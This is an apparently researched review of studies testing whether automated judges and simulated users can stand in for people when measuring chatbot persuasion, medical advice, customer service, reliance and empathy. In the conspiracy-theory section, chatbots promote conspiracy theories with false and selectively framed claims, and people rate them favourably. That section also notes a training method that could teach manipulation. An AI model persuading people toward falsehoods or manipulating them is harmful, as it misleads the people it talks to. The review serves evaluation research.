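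Training didn't help either. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write an argument and then a version meant to be more persuasive, and trained a scoring model on 10,000 of these pairs. The scoring model chose correctly in 47% of the human pairs. GPT-4o-mini's attempts to be more persuasive are evidently a poor guide to what persuades people.

These judges are now old. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better on ChangeMyView, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

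### Judges that confuse agreement with persuasiveness

Judges may fail partly because they give higher scores to claims that fit what they learned in training. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of nearly identical sentences. Human raters gave both "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness, but a judge gave the first 1 and the second 6. The judge praised the second sentence's reliance on evidence, although that sentence contains none.

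All 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested showed this bias. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation was 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.6 for Aya Expanse 8B. The largest gaps, for misinformation, reached 3.4 points. The researchers tried four prompts, including one with an instruction to assess the rhetoric whether or not the judge agreed with the claim, but none removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation.

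For 88% of the bare assertions that scored 5 or more, the judge wrote in its reasons that the sentence offered no support but still gave it a high score, often because it was generally accepted. So a developer can't catch the bias by checking whether the judge's reasons mention the missing evidence.

One objection is that it is reasonable to use a claim's truth as a clue to the strength of an argument for it, since true claims usually have better arguments. To test this, the researchers invented a person called Dr Soriel Anvik and trained a model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising Anvik. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most extreme examples, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. Since there is no truth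 about Anvik for the model to track, the training alone must have changed its scores.

The same bias appeared when models graded essays. GPT-4o-mini's scores for equally well-written essays differed by 2.8 points depending on their conclusion. Many of the models tested are small, and the study doesn't establish how large the bias is in the strongest current models.

The bias would do the most damage in safety testing, where developers want to know how well a chatbot could argue for something false or dangerous. Such a judge marks down those arguments. It could rate a model as unpersuasive because it disagrees with the conclusion, while people who know less about the subject are convinced.

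### Simulated people are too easy to persuade

A researcher can also have a model play the person being persuaded and track its stated opinion, instead of asking a judge for a verdict. Bozdag and colleagues did this with the claims from Anthropic's study. Their simulated targets changed their opinions most for Claude 3 Opus, less for Claude 3 Haiku and least for Claude 2, the same order as in the human data. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of three models would match one time in six.

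Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, ran a more demanding comparison. They tried to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour in three groups of about 1,200:

- real American adults, of whom 1,129 remained in the analysis
- simulated participants, each a language model with the profile of one of those adults
- synthetic participants, each a language model with an invented profile

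Each participant read a static message or talked to a chatbot for five rounds. Each message or chatbot used one of four strategies, such as asking people to imagine their future selves or appealing to their sense of right and wrong. All three groups answered the same questions before and after. The table shows the average changes, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Real | Simulated | Synthetic |
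|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| Intention to act | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.187 |
| Sustainable consumption | 0.017 | 0.139 | 0.246 |

Real people's intentions barely rose. The intentions of simulated participants based on real profiles rose about 16 times as much, and those of synthetic participants about 27 times as much. Real profiles therefore made the simulation more accurate, but not nearly accurate enough to estimate the size of the effect.

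The participants also reported how much single-use plastic they already used. A short conversation can't change past behaviour, and real people's answers stayed the same, but those of the simulated and synthetic groups shifted by 0.21 and 0.17. The researchers take this as a sign of social desirability bias, meaning the models gave answers that would look good after a talk about plastic.

The simulation showed little sign of ranking the strategies correctly, which could have made it useful even though it exaggerated every effect. Across the four strategies, the correlation between synthetic and real participants' changes in climate belief was −0.89, so the strategies that worked best on synthetic participants tended to work worst on people. But with only four strategies, even a correlation this strong isn't statistically significant, and real people's beliefs changed so little that there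 was hardly a ranking to predict.

Doudkin and colleagues had also used synthetic participants to choose the strategies. They tested seven in 15,000 synthetic trials and kept the four that performed best. Scientific information and social norms were among those they dropped. They didn't test these two on real participants, so either might have worked better on people than the four they kept.

### A simulated target with explicit beliefs

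Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic target for persuasion in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Their system, PersuasionTrace, first recorded how real people's beliefs changed during a conversation with GPT-5 by asking them to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message. About half of the people hardly changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved part of the way back, a pattern that a single before-and-after measurement would have missed.

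The simulated target keeps its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements that each have a probability. For the claim "Social media are making people stupid", one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. If that belief becomes more probable, so does the main claim. The target handles each message from the persuader in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores which beliefs each one bears on, how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
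2. A fixed formula adjusts the probabilities, giving more weight to the kind of argument that this particular target responds to.
3. A language model writes the target's reply to fit the new probabilities.

The formula controls how far the target's opinion moves, whereas in an ordinary simulation the model that writes the reply also determines the movement. The researchers compared their target with a plain language model and with a model that had the belief network in its prompt but no formula.

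| Measure | Belief network with formula | Plain model | Model with network in prompt | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a person's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |

An automated judge, GPT-5.4, assigned the human-likeness scores, so they may be weaker evidence of success than they appear. A judge that can't predict which arguments persuade people may also misjudge whether a change of belief is realistic.

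The second row compares the simulations with real people, and there the advantage almost disappears. It covers 76 people and a single claim, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot signal. The figure for real people is the error from using one participant's answers to predict those of another who started with similar beliefs. All three simulations had slightly lower errors, probably because individuals vary so much that a middling guess is more accurate than another person's actual answer. A low error therefore doesn't prove that a simulation reproduces how people change their minds.

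The strongest argument for the belief network is that both ordinary simulations, the alternatives to it, shifted more in response to bare repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. The researchers tested this with a persuader that only restated the claim at every turn, in the form "This proposition is true". In one case, a plain model put the probability that governments should have the right to censor the internet at 3%. That probability stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92% after repetition.

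The ordinary simulations were also easier to move in one direction than the other. One simulated target started at 1% support for restoring felons' right to vote, and GPT-5 raised that to 93%. When the same simulation started at 99% support, GPT-5's arguments against restoring the right had no effect. This resembles the belief bias in judges, since the model's own leanings seem to determine which arguments succeed.

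These faults change which persuader appears to be best. The researchers tested five leading models and the repeating persuader on each simulation. The repeating persuader ranked second of the six with the plain model, first with the model that had the network in its prompt, and last with the belief network. Last place is the most believable of these rankings, but no real people faced the same six persuaders, so the order of the other five is unconfirmed.

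Simulated targets are also used in training. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that rewards a persuader after each turn according to how far the simulated target's beliefs have moved. If the target is swayed by repetition, a model trained this way could learn to repeat itself. A target that responds more like a real person would avoid that problem, but training against it could make a chatbot better at manipulating people, a risk that Moore and colleagues acknowledge.

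### People's ratings of a chatbot that promotes conspiracies

Recipients' own ratings are another possible substitute for measuring persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that collected both these ratings and measurements of persuasion. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

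The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when debunking it, and the two effects didn't differ significantly in size. The experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation, so the firmest result is the gap of about 26 points between the two groups.

Participants rated the chatbot that misled them higher than the debunking chatbot for giving them new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Yet an automated fact-check found that 26.5% of the misleading chatbot's supporting claims were false, compared with 11.8% for the debunking chatbot. The second experiment, with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, produced similar ratings.

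The ratings favoured the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories over the one that debunked them, although both shifted beliefs by about the same amount. A developer who relied on the ratings would therefore choose the chatbot that spread falsehoods. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking chatbot was rated lower because it had to challenge a theory that participants already found partly credible, while the other chatbot affirmed it. Conspiracy theories may also offer more surprises than the official account.

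This preference isn't universal. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, a combined rating favoured the debunking chatbots by 0.23 standard deviations. The later experiments used different instructions and newer models, so the preference may depend on how the chatbot argues.

Automated judges were useful in these experiments because the researchers asked them about the text rather than its effect. One judge decided whether the chatbot had tried to persuade in the assigned direction. In earlier validation, its kappa with human coders was 0.66, about as high as the coders' kappa with each other and far above the 0.178 that GPT-5.5 achieved in predicting deltas.

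A judge that checks facts would still miss some of the danger. In the third experiment, telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points but didn't eliminate it. Across the first three experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5 to 12 points. The chatbot could mislead people by selecting facts and leaving out their context.

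In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it promoted a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when it debunked one. But promotion increased the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Across the four models, debunking cut that share by 23.9 points, and it made people less willing to spread the theory even when it hadn't reduced their belief.

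## Helpfulness: medical advice and customer service

Helpfulness is easier to check than persuasion when a task has a right answer. For example, researchers can check whether people who ask a chatbot about a headache choose suitable care, and compare their choices with those of people who have only a search engine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison with 1,298 people in the UK. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

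### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what was important.

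Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a type of care and naming all the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each group supplied 600 answers.

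The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined. This implies that at most about 48% of the control group's answers named one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Across the study, people chose the right care 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

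The paper's abstract describes both results as "no better than the control group", which understates the difference in naming conditions. In a public summary, Bean and colleagues overstate the findings by concluding that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The control group did better at naming conditions but not at choosing care, which matters more to a patient's safety.

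People who had used GPT-4o named relevant conditions less often than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, so asking users for their opinions would not have revealed the problem.

### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues searched each conversation for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see how far the right answer got.

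| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

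On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the user had a correct suggestion to accept or reject. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

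The chatbots also made mistakes. Two began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a user in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two users described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second user said the headache had come on suddenly, an important warning sign, though Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. A good doctor would have asked the first user how the headache started.

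Even when the chatbot mentioned the right condition, people often left it out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They were therefore hardly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the chatbot's suggestions.

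The scoring may exaggerate the overall loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so a long list had a better chance than a short one. A model given the whole scenario and asked for all relevant conditions can easily write a long list, while most people named one or two. This could explain some of the fall from 94.9%, but not why chatbot users did worse than the control group, whose answers the researchers scored the same way.

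### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tested whether two automated methods could have predicted these results without recruiting participants. The first used 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, drawn from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. Their exam scores were higher than users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than users' scores for choosing care in 26 of the 30.

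The models' exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with their users' scores, so the exam did not identify the scenarios in which people would struggle. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

The researchers then replaced the human participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which they instructed to have no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. Each simulated patient read a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The team ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, or 300 in total.

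The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right care in 57.3%. The simulation therefore reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions, compared with the models working alone. It reproduced none of the drop in choosing care, because the models alone had averaged 56.3%.

The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. People with the same chatbot and scenario made different choices because they noticed different symptoms and asked different questions. The ten simulated patients were copies of one model with the same instructions, so their results are closer to repeated interviews with one patient than to interviews with ten different patients.

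To see whether the simulation could at least be used to identify the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a line relating simulated patients' scores to people's scores. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored ten points higher wherever simulated patients did, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores were no help in predicting which scenarios people found difficult.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
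|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated patients' results slightly predicted how well real people chose the right level of care. With GPT-4o, the slope was 0.33, meaning that people did about 33 percentage points better in scenarios that simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. For identifying conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative. Each slope was estimated from only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide and the study could have missed a modest relationship. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on these simulated patients to find the cases that would confuse real ones.

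The same problem appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Across questions, the model's accuracy on its own had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If the two accuracies had been equal on every question, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with sampling noise.

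GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. Testing without users ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated how much a person would gain by switching to the better one. Users left information out of their questions, which limited GPT-4o's performance. They also sometimes caught mistakes, which helped more with Llama because it made more of them.

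In Chang and colleagues' study, people did better on the harder mathematics questions with GPT-4o than by themselves, whereas Bean's participants gained nothing from using it. One likely reason is that Chang's comparison group worked unaided, while Bean's could use the internet, including the National Health Service website.

*ChatBench* also offers some hope for simulated users. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of their human data and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26, but it required collecting thousands of human conversations on the same kind of task.

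### Older models and written cases

Bean's results may not hold for current models, because the team collected its data between August and October 2024 and all three models were out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem with naming conditions, which the old models could already do in 95% of cases. To help users more, a chatbot would have to ask about symptoms users leave out and make its main recommendation hard to overlook, and current models may well do both better. The choice of care also left a lot of room for improvement, since the old models got it wrong nearly half the time even without a user.

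Participants were also acting out written cases, for a flat payment of £2.25. A real patient would probably try harder, and could answer a follow-up question that the scenario didn't cover. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they don't get a written list of all their symptoms. It isn't clear whether acting made the chatbots look better or worse. The control group was acting too, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the percentages.

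Other researchers have designed trials that could answer some of these objections. The largest is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its registration, participants used either a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers planned to compare participants' final answers with their first guesses, with the model's answers when used alone and with doctors' decisions. Recording first guesses lets the researchers measure how much each person's answer changed, which Bean's study couldn't do.

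Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is a trial of 220 people that began in July 2026. It addresses the two points at which Bean's participants lost the right answer. One version of GPT-4o must ask about the user's medical history before it suggests anything, and must then list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what care to seek. The control group gets ordinary GPT-4o. If people do better with the new version, the way the chatbot conducted the conversation was at least part of the problem. The trial uses the same old model as Bean's study, so it won't show how people do with current ones.

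*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) is a randomised trial of a purpose-built chatbot that real patients used before seeing a specialist. Its main outcomes were the length of the consultation, the coordination of care and the ease of communication. These are measured effects on real care, but they don't show whether someone alone at home would recognise an emergency.

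### When the answer format changes the score

The way a test asks for an answer can also change how safe a chatbot appears. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompts required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately, and did not allow it to ask questions.

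In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 basic cases from that study to six newer models in four formats. They tested the models through programming interfaces, did not test ChatGPT Health, and had no human participants. The emergency rate covers only the four cases in which D was the only acceptable answer.

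| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, letter answer | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answer format had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on how often the models under-triaged emergencies. Given the same patient-style messages, they under-triaged 50.0% of emergencies when they answered in their own words and 20.8% when they had to pick a letter.

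Two automated judges converted the free-text answers into letters. Every answer they counted as under-triage received a C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but these answers typically told the patient to be seen that day. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models told patients to check their glucose and ketones and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The judges' instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so much of the important advice did not affect the score.

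One doctor reviewed a small sample of the free-text answers and considered 20 of 23 safe. The doctor's opinion of the right care often fell outside the range that the original study accepted, so some of the apparent errors were disagreements between doctors. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in their advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

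The effect doesn't have a consistent direction. In an earlier experiment with different cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter, but in every trial when they could write freely. They concluded in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, that more natural questions improved the models' triage, but withdrew that as a general claim in the revised version.

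This weakens any claim about how often chatbots miss emergencies, including the 56.3% accuracy that Bean and colleagues report for models choosing the level of care on their own. It affects their main result less, because chatbot users and the control group answered the same multiple-choice question, so the format can't easily explain why the chatbots gave people no advantage. And when a chatbot outside a study says "go to hospital if it gets worse", the patient has to decide what to do, as Bean's participants did.

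### Customers who are too easy to help

The customer service chatbot that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded more often with most simulated users than with people, although customer service seems better suited to simulation than medical advice. Its tasks are narrower, and a computer can check whether the chatbot changed the right booking. Zhou and colleagues' measurements of individual messages help explain why the chatbot did better with most simulated users. The table compares people with GPT-4o playing the customer in the same tasks.

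| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers often give a name, an email address, an order number and a date straight away, so the chatbot never has to ask for them. A person might open with just "Hi, I need help with a return". A person might also call a fee ridiculous, while a simulated customer would politely try something else.

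Zhou and colleagues combined these and other differences into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 for similarity to one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation scored even lower, from 46.9 to 67.2. The chatbot succeeded less often with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following the task instructions, not because they were realistic. The simulator in *ChatBench* probably benefited from training on the same task it later simulated.

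Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem either. The researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its success rates moved further from those of real users.

The simulators' ratings were also unreliable. GPT-5.1 rated the chatbot higher than people did on human-likeness and on whether they would use it again, but slightly lower, by 0.15 points, on whether it had completed the task. A developer therefore couldn't correct GPT-5.1's scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

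The computer's check of the final booking or order also differed from users' judgments. Users considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and they judged 33% of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses much of what users care about. The check requires an exact match with one expected result, so it can reject a reasonable alternative.

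But the users aren't necessarily right, because a customer can't see the company's database and may leave happy with a flight booked for the wrong day. The check and the user's rating measure different things, and a company would want to know about both a wrong booking and an unhappy customer.

Almost all of these results come from conversations with a single chatbot, GPT-5.2. They show that simulated customers make a chatbot look better than it is, but they don't show whether tests with simulated customers would rank two chatbots in the wrong order.

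### Simulated customers and dialects

An average can hide large differences between groups of users. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete online shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the customer-service chatbot. To choose the tasks, they first ran each one five times with GPT-4o also simulating the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%.

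With American participants, the chatbot succeeded on 45.2% of tasks overall, but the rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average was almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second.

The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 of these participants spoke African American Vernacular English. The overall difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't significant.

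Because the two American groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that wording alone caused the gap. The chatbot more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks against 25.2%). This could be because it misunderstood them or because they gave it different information.

The simulation was also wrong about which tasks were hard. The chatbot succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

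Some of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If a chatbot has a 20% chance of completing a task, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, which would make the task look impossible. Some of the "impossible" tasks were therefore bound to look easier in a new test, whoever the customers were. This can't explain the difference between dialects, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks.

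The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and found that the causes of failure differed too. With simulated customers, they blamed the chatbot alone for 48.9% of failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the chatbot for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%, often because the person had misunderstood something or made only part of the request. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the chatbot's execution and too little on helping it handle confused customers.

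### Predicting whether people rely on an answer

Bean's participants often saw a correct suggestion and didn't use it, so it would be useful to predict when people will rely on a chatbot. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) tested whether language models could predict this.

Wang and Hu used the results of Rel-A.I., a 2025 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. In one part of the study, 50 people saw the beginning of a chatbot's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to rely on the chatbot or look the answer up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including college mathematics and law. Wang and Hu put the same questions to several models. The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on the chatbot, averaged across the five subjects.

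| Chatbot's wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| Hedged | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% | 0% | 77% |

Mistral Small and Qwen both relied more on confident wording, as people did, so a developer could have used them to find which wording people would trust most. But the effect was much smaller in both models than in people. Compared with unsure wording, confident wording raised people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by only 32.

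Across all 15 combinations of subject and wording, Mistral Small's rates were wrong by 22.5 points on average. Guessing the overall human average every time would have given an error of 27.2 points, which isn't much worse, although that guess requires the human data.

The models were even less useful for comparing subjects. People relied on the chatbot slightly more for mathematics than for law. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no differences would have given an average error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the study with new participants would have differed from the original by about 3.5 points.

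All the models were fairly small and free to download, with at most 72 billion parameters, so a leading model might do better. The human data are also limited, because Rel-A.I. published only group averages, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which wording went with which question.

They also tried giving the models different personalities, such as that of someone who habitually checks answers. This reduced Phi 3.5 mini's average error in how often people rely on the chatbot from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but increased its error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

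## Empathy in written replies

Bean and colleagues could check people's medical decisions against doctors' answers, but researchers have no such reference for empathy. They have to ask a judge, an observer or the recipient how empathetic a reply is, and only the recipient knows what they hoped to hear.

Psychologists often divide empathy into three parts, which Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, define as follows:

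- Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person thinks or feels.
- Emotional empathy is sharing that feeling.
- Motivational empathy is wanting to improve the other person's well-being.

These definitions describe what happens in someone's mind, so researchers have to adapt them to text. Festor and colleagues asked readers whether the author of some advice seemed to detect the recipient's emotions, have similar emotions or experiences, and be motivated to engage with them. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) instead lists seven things a chatbot's user can observe, such as whether the chatbot recognised their feelings, showed interest in their situation and remembered what they had said earlier.

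### A judge at the top of its scale

*EmplifAI* (She, Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, 2026) had language models write short Japanese dialogues between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 dialogues from each model on seven measures, each from 1 to 5. Three crowdworkers rated each dialogue on the same measures.

Gemini gave OpenAI's o3-pro an average of 4.97 for how well it understood the patient, while people gave it 4.24. The table shows the results for general empathy.

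| Model that wrote the dialogues | Judge | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | cannot be calculated |
| DeepSeek (32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini gave all 100 of o3-pro's dialogues the top score for empathy. Because of this ceiling effect, a developer couldn't use the scores to find o3-pro's weaker replies or to see whether a new version had improved. It is also impossible to calculate a correlation between these scores and another set, because Gemini's scores don't vary.

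The other measures were hardly more informative. An average of 4.97 across 100 dialogues means that at most three scored below 5. The correlations that She and colleagues could calculate for o3-pro were between −0.04 and 0.16, and none was statistically significant.

For the other three models, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across the seven measures, so the judge could tell better dialogues from worse ones to some extent. Some of this agreement may have been easy to achieve, because the researchers automatically gave the lowest score to any dialogue that ignored the required format. A few obviously broken dialogues can raise a correlation considerably.

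The judge also ranked o3-pro above DeepSeek on all seven measures. People rated the two about equally for empathy and put DeepSeek slightly ahead for harmlessness and for giving the patient a sense of security.

To find out why, She and colleagues read the dialogues with the largest disagreements and asked Gemini to explain its scores. Gemini gave high scores for politeness, accuracy and constructive advice, while the crowdworkers cared more about whether the supporter acknowledged the patient's frustration. In one case, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it, which was sensible but not very comforting. The researchers also suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too weak to find fault with o3-pro's writing.

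### Well-liked replies that follow a template

Asking a judge to compare two replies avoids the ceiling, since the judge can't choose both. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 163 messages from prostate cancer patients and their doctors' answers. The doctors' answers averaged only 66 words. Two judges, Qwen3 and Llama 3, chose the AI reply over the doctor's in more than 90% of pairs.

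Three men who had undergone the same operation as the patients also compared replies. Their alignment with the two judges was 0.57 and 0.55, against 0.23 in earlier work that didn't allow ties. This is a clear improvement, but the men still disagreed a lot with judges that so consistently prefer one side.

Rewarding empathy can also make a medical reply less reliable, which a judge that scores only empathy would not detect. Luo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit the doctors' answers to be more empathetic. When they changed the instruction from "empathic" to "extreme empathic", the doctors' answers supported 78% of the medical facts in the edited replies, down from 91%.

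Human readers also tend to prefer AI replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from three models and from people with a background in psychology to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Readers rated the models' replies about 0.4 standard deviations higher for empathy. The paper also cites two reviews in which AI did better, one in all 19 comparisons and the other in 13 of 15 studies.

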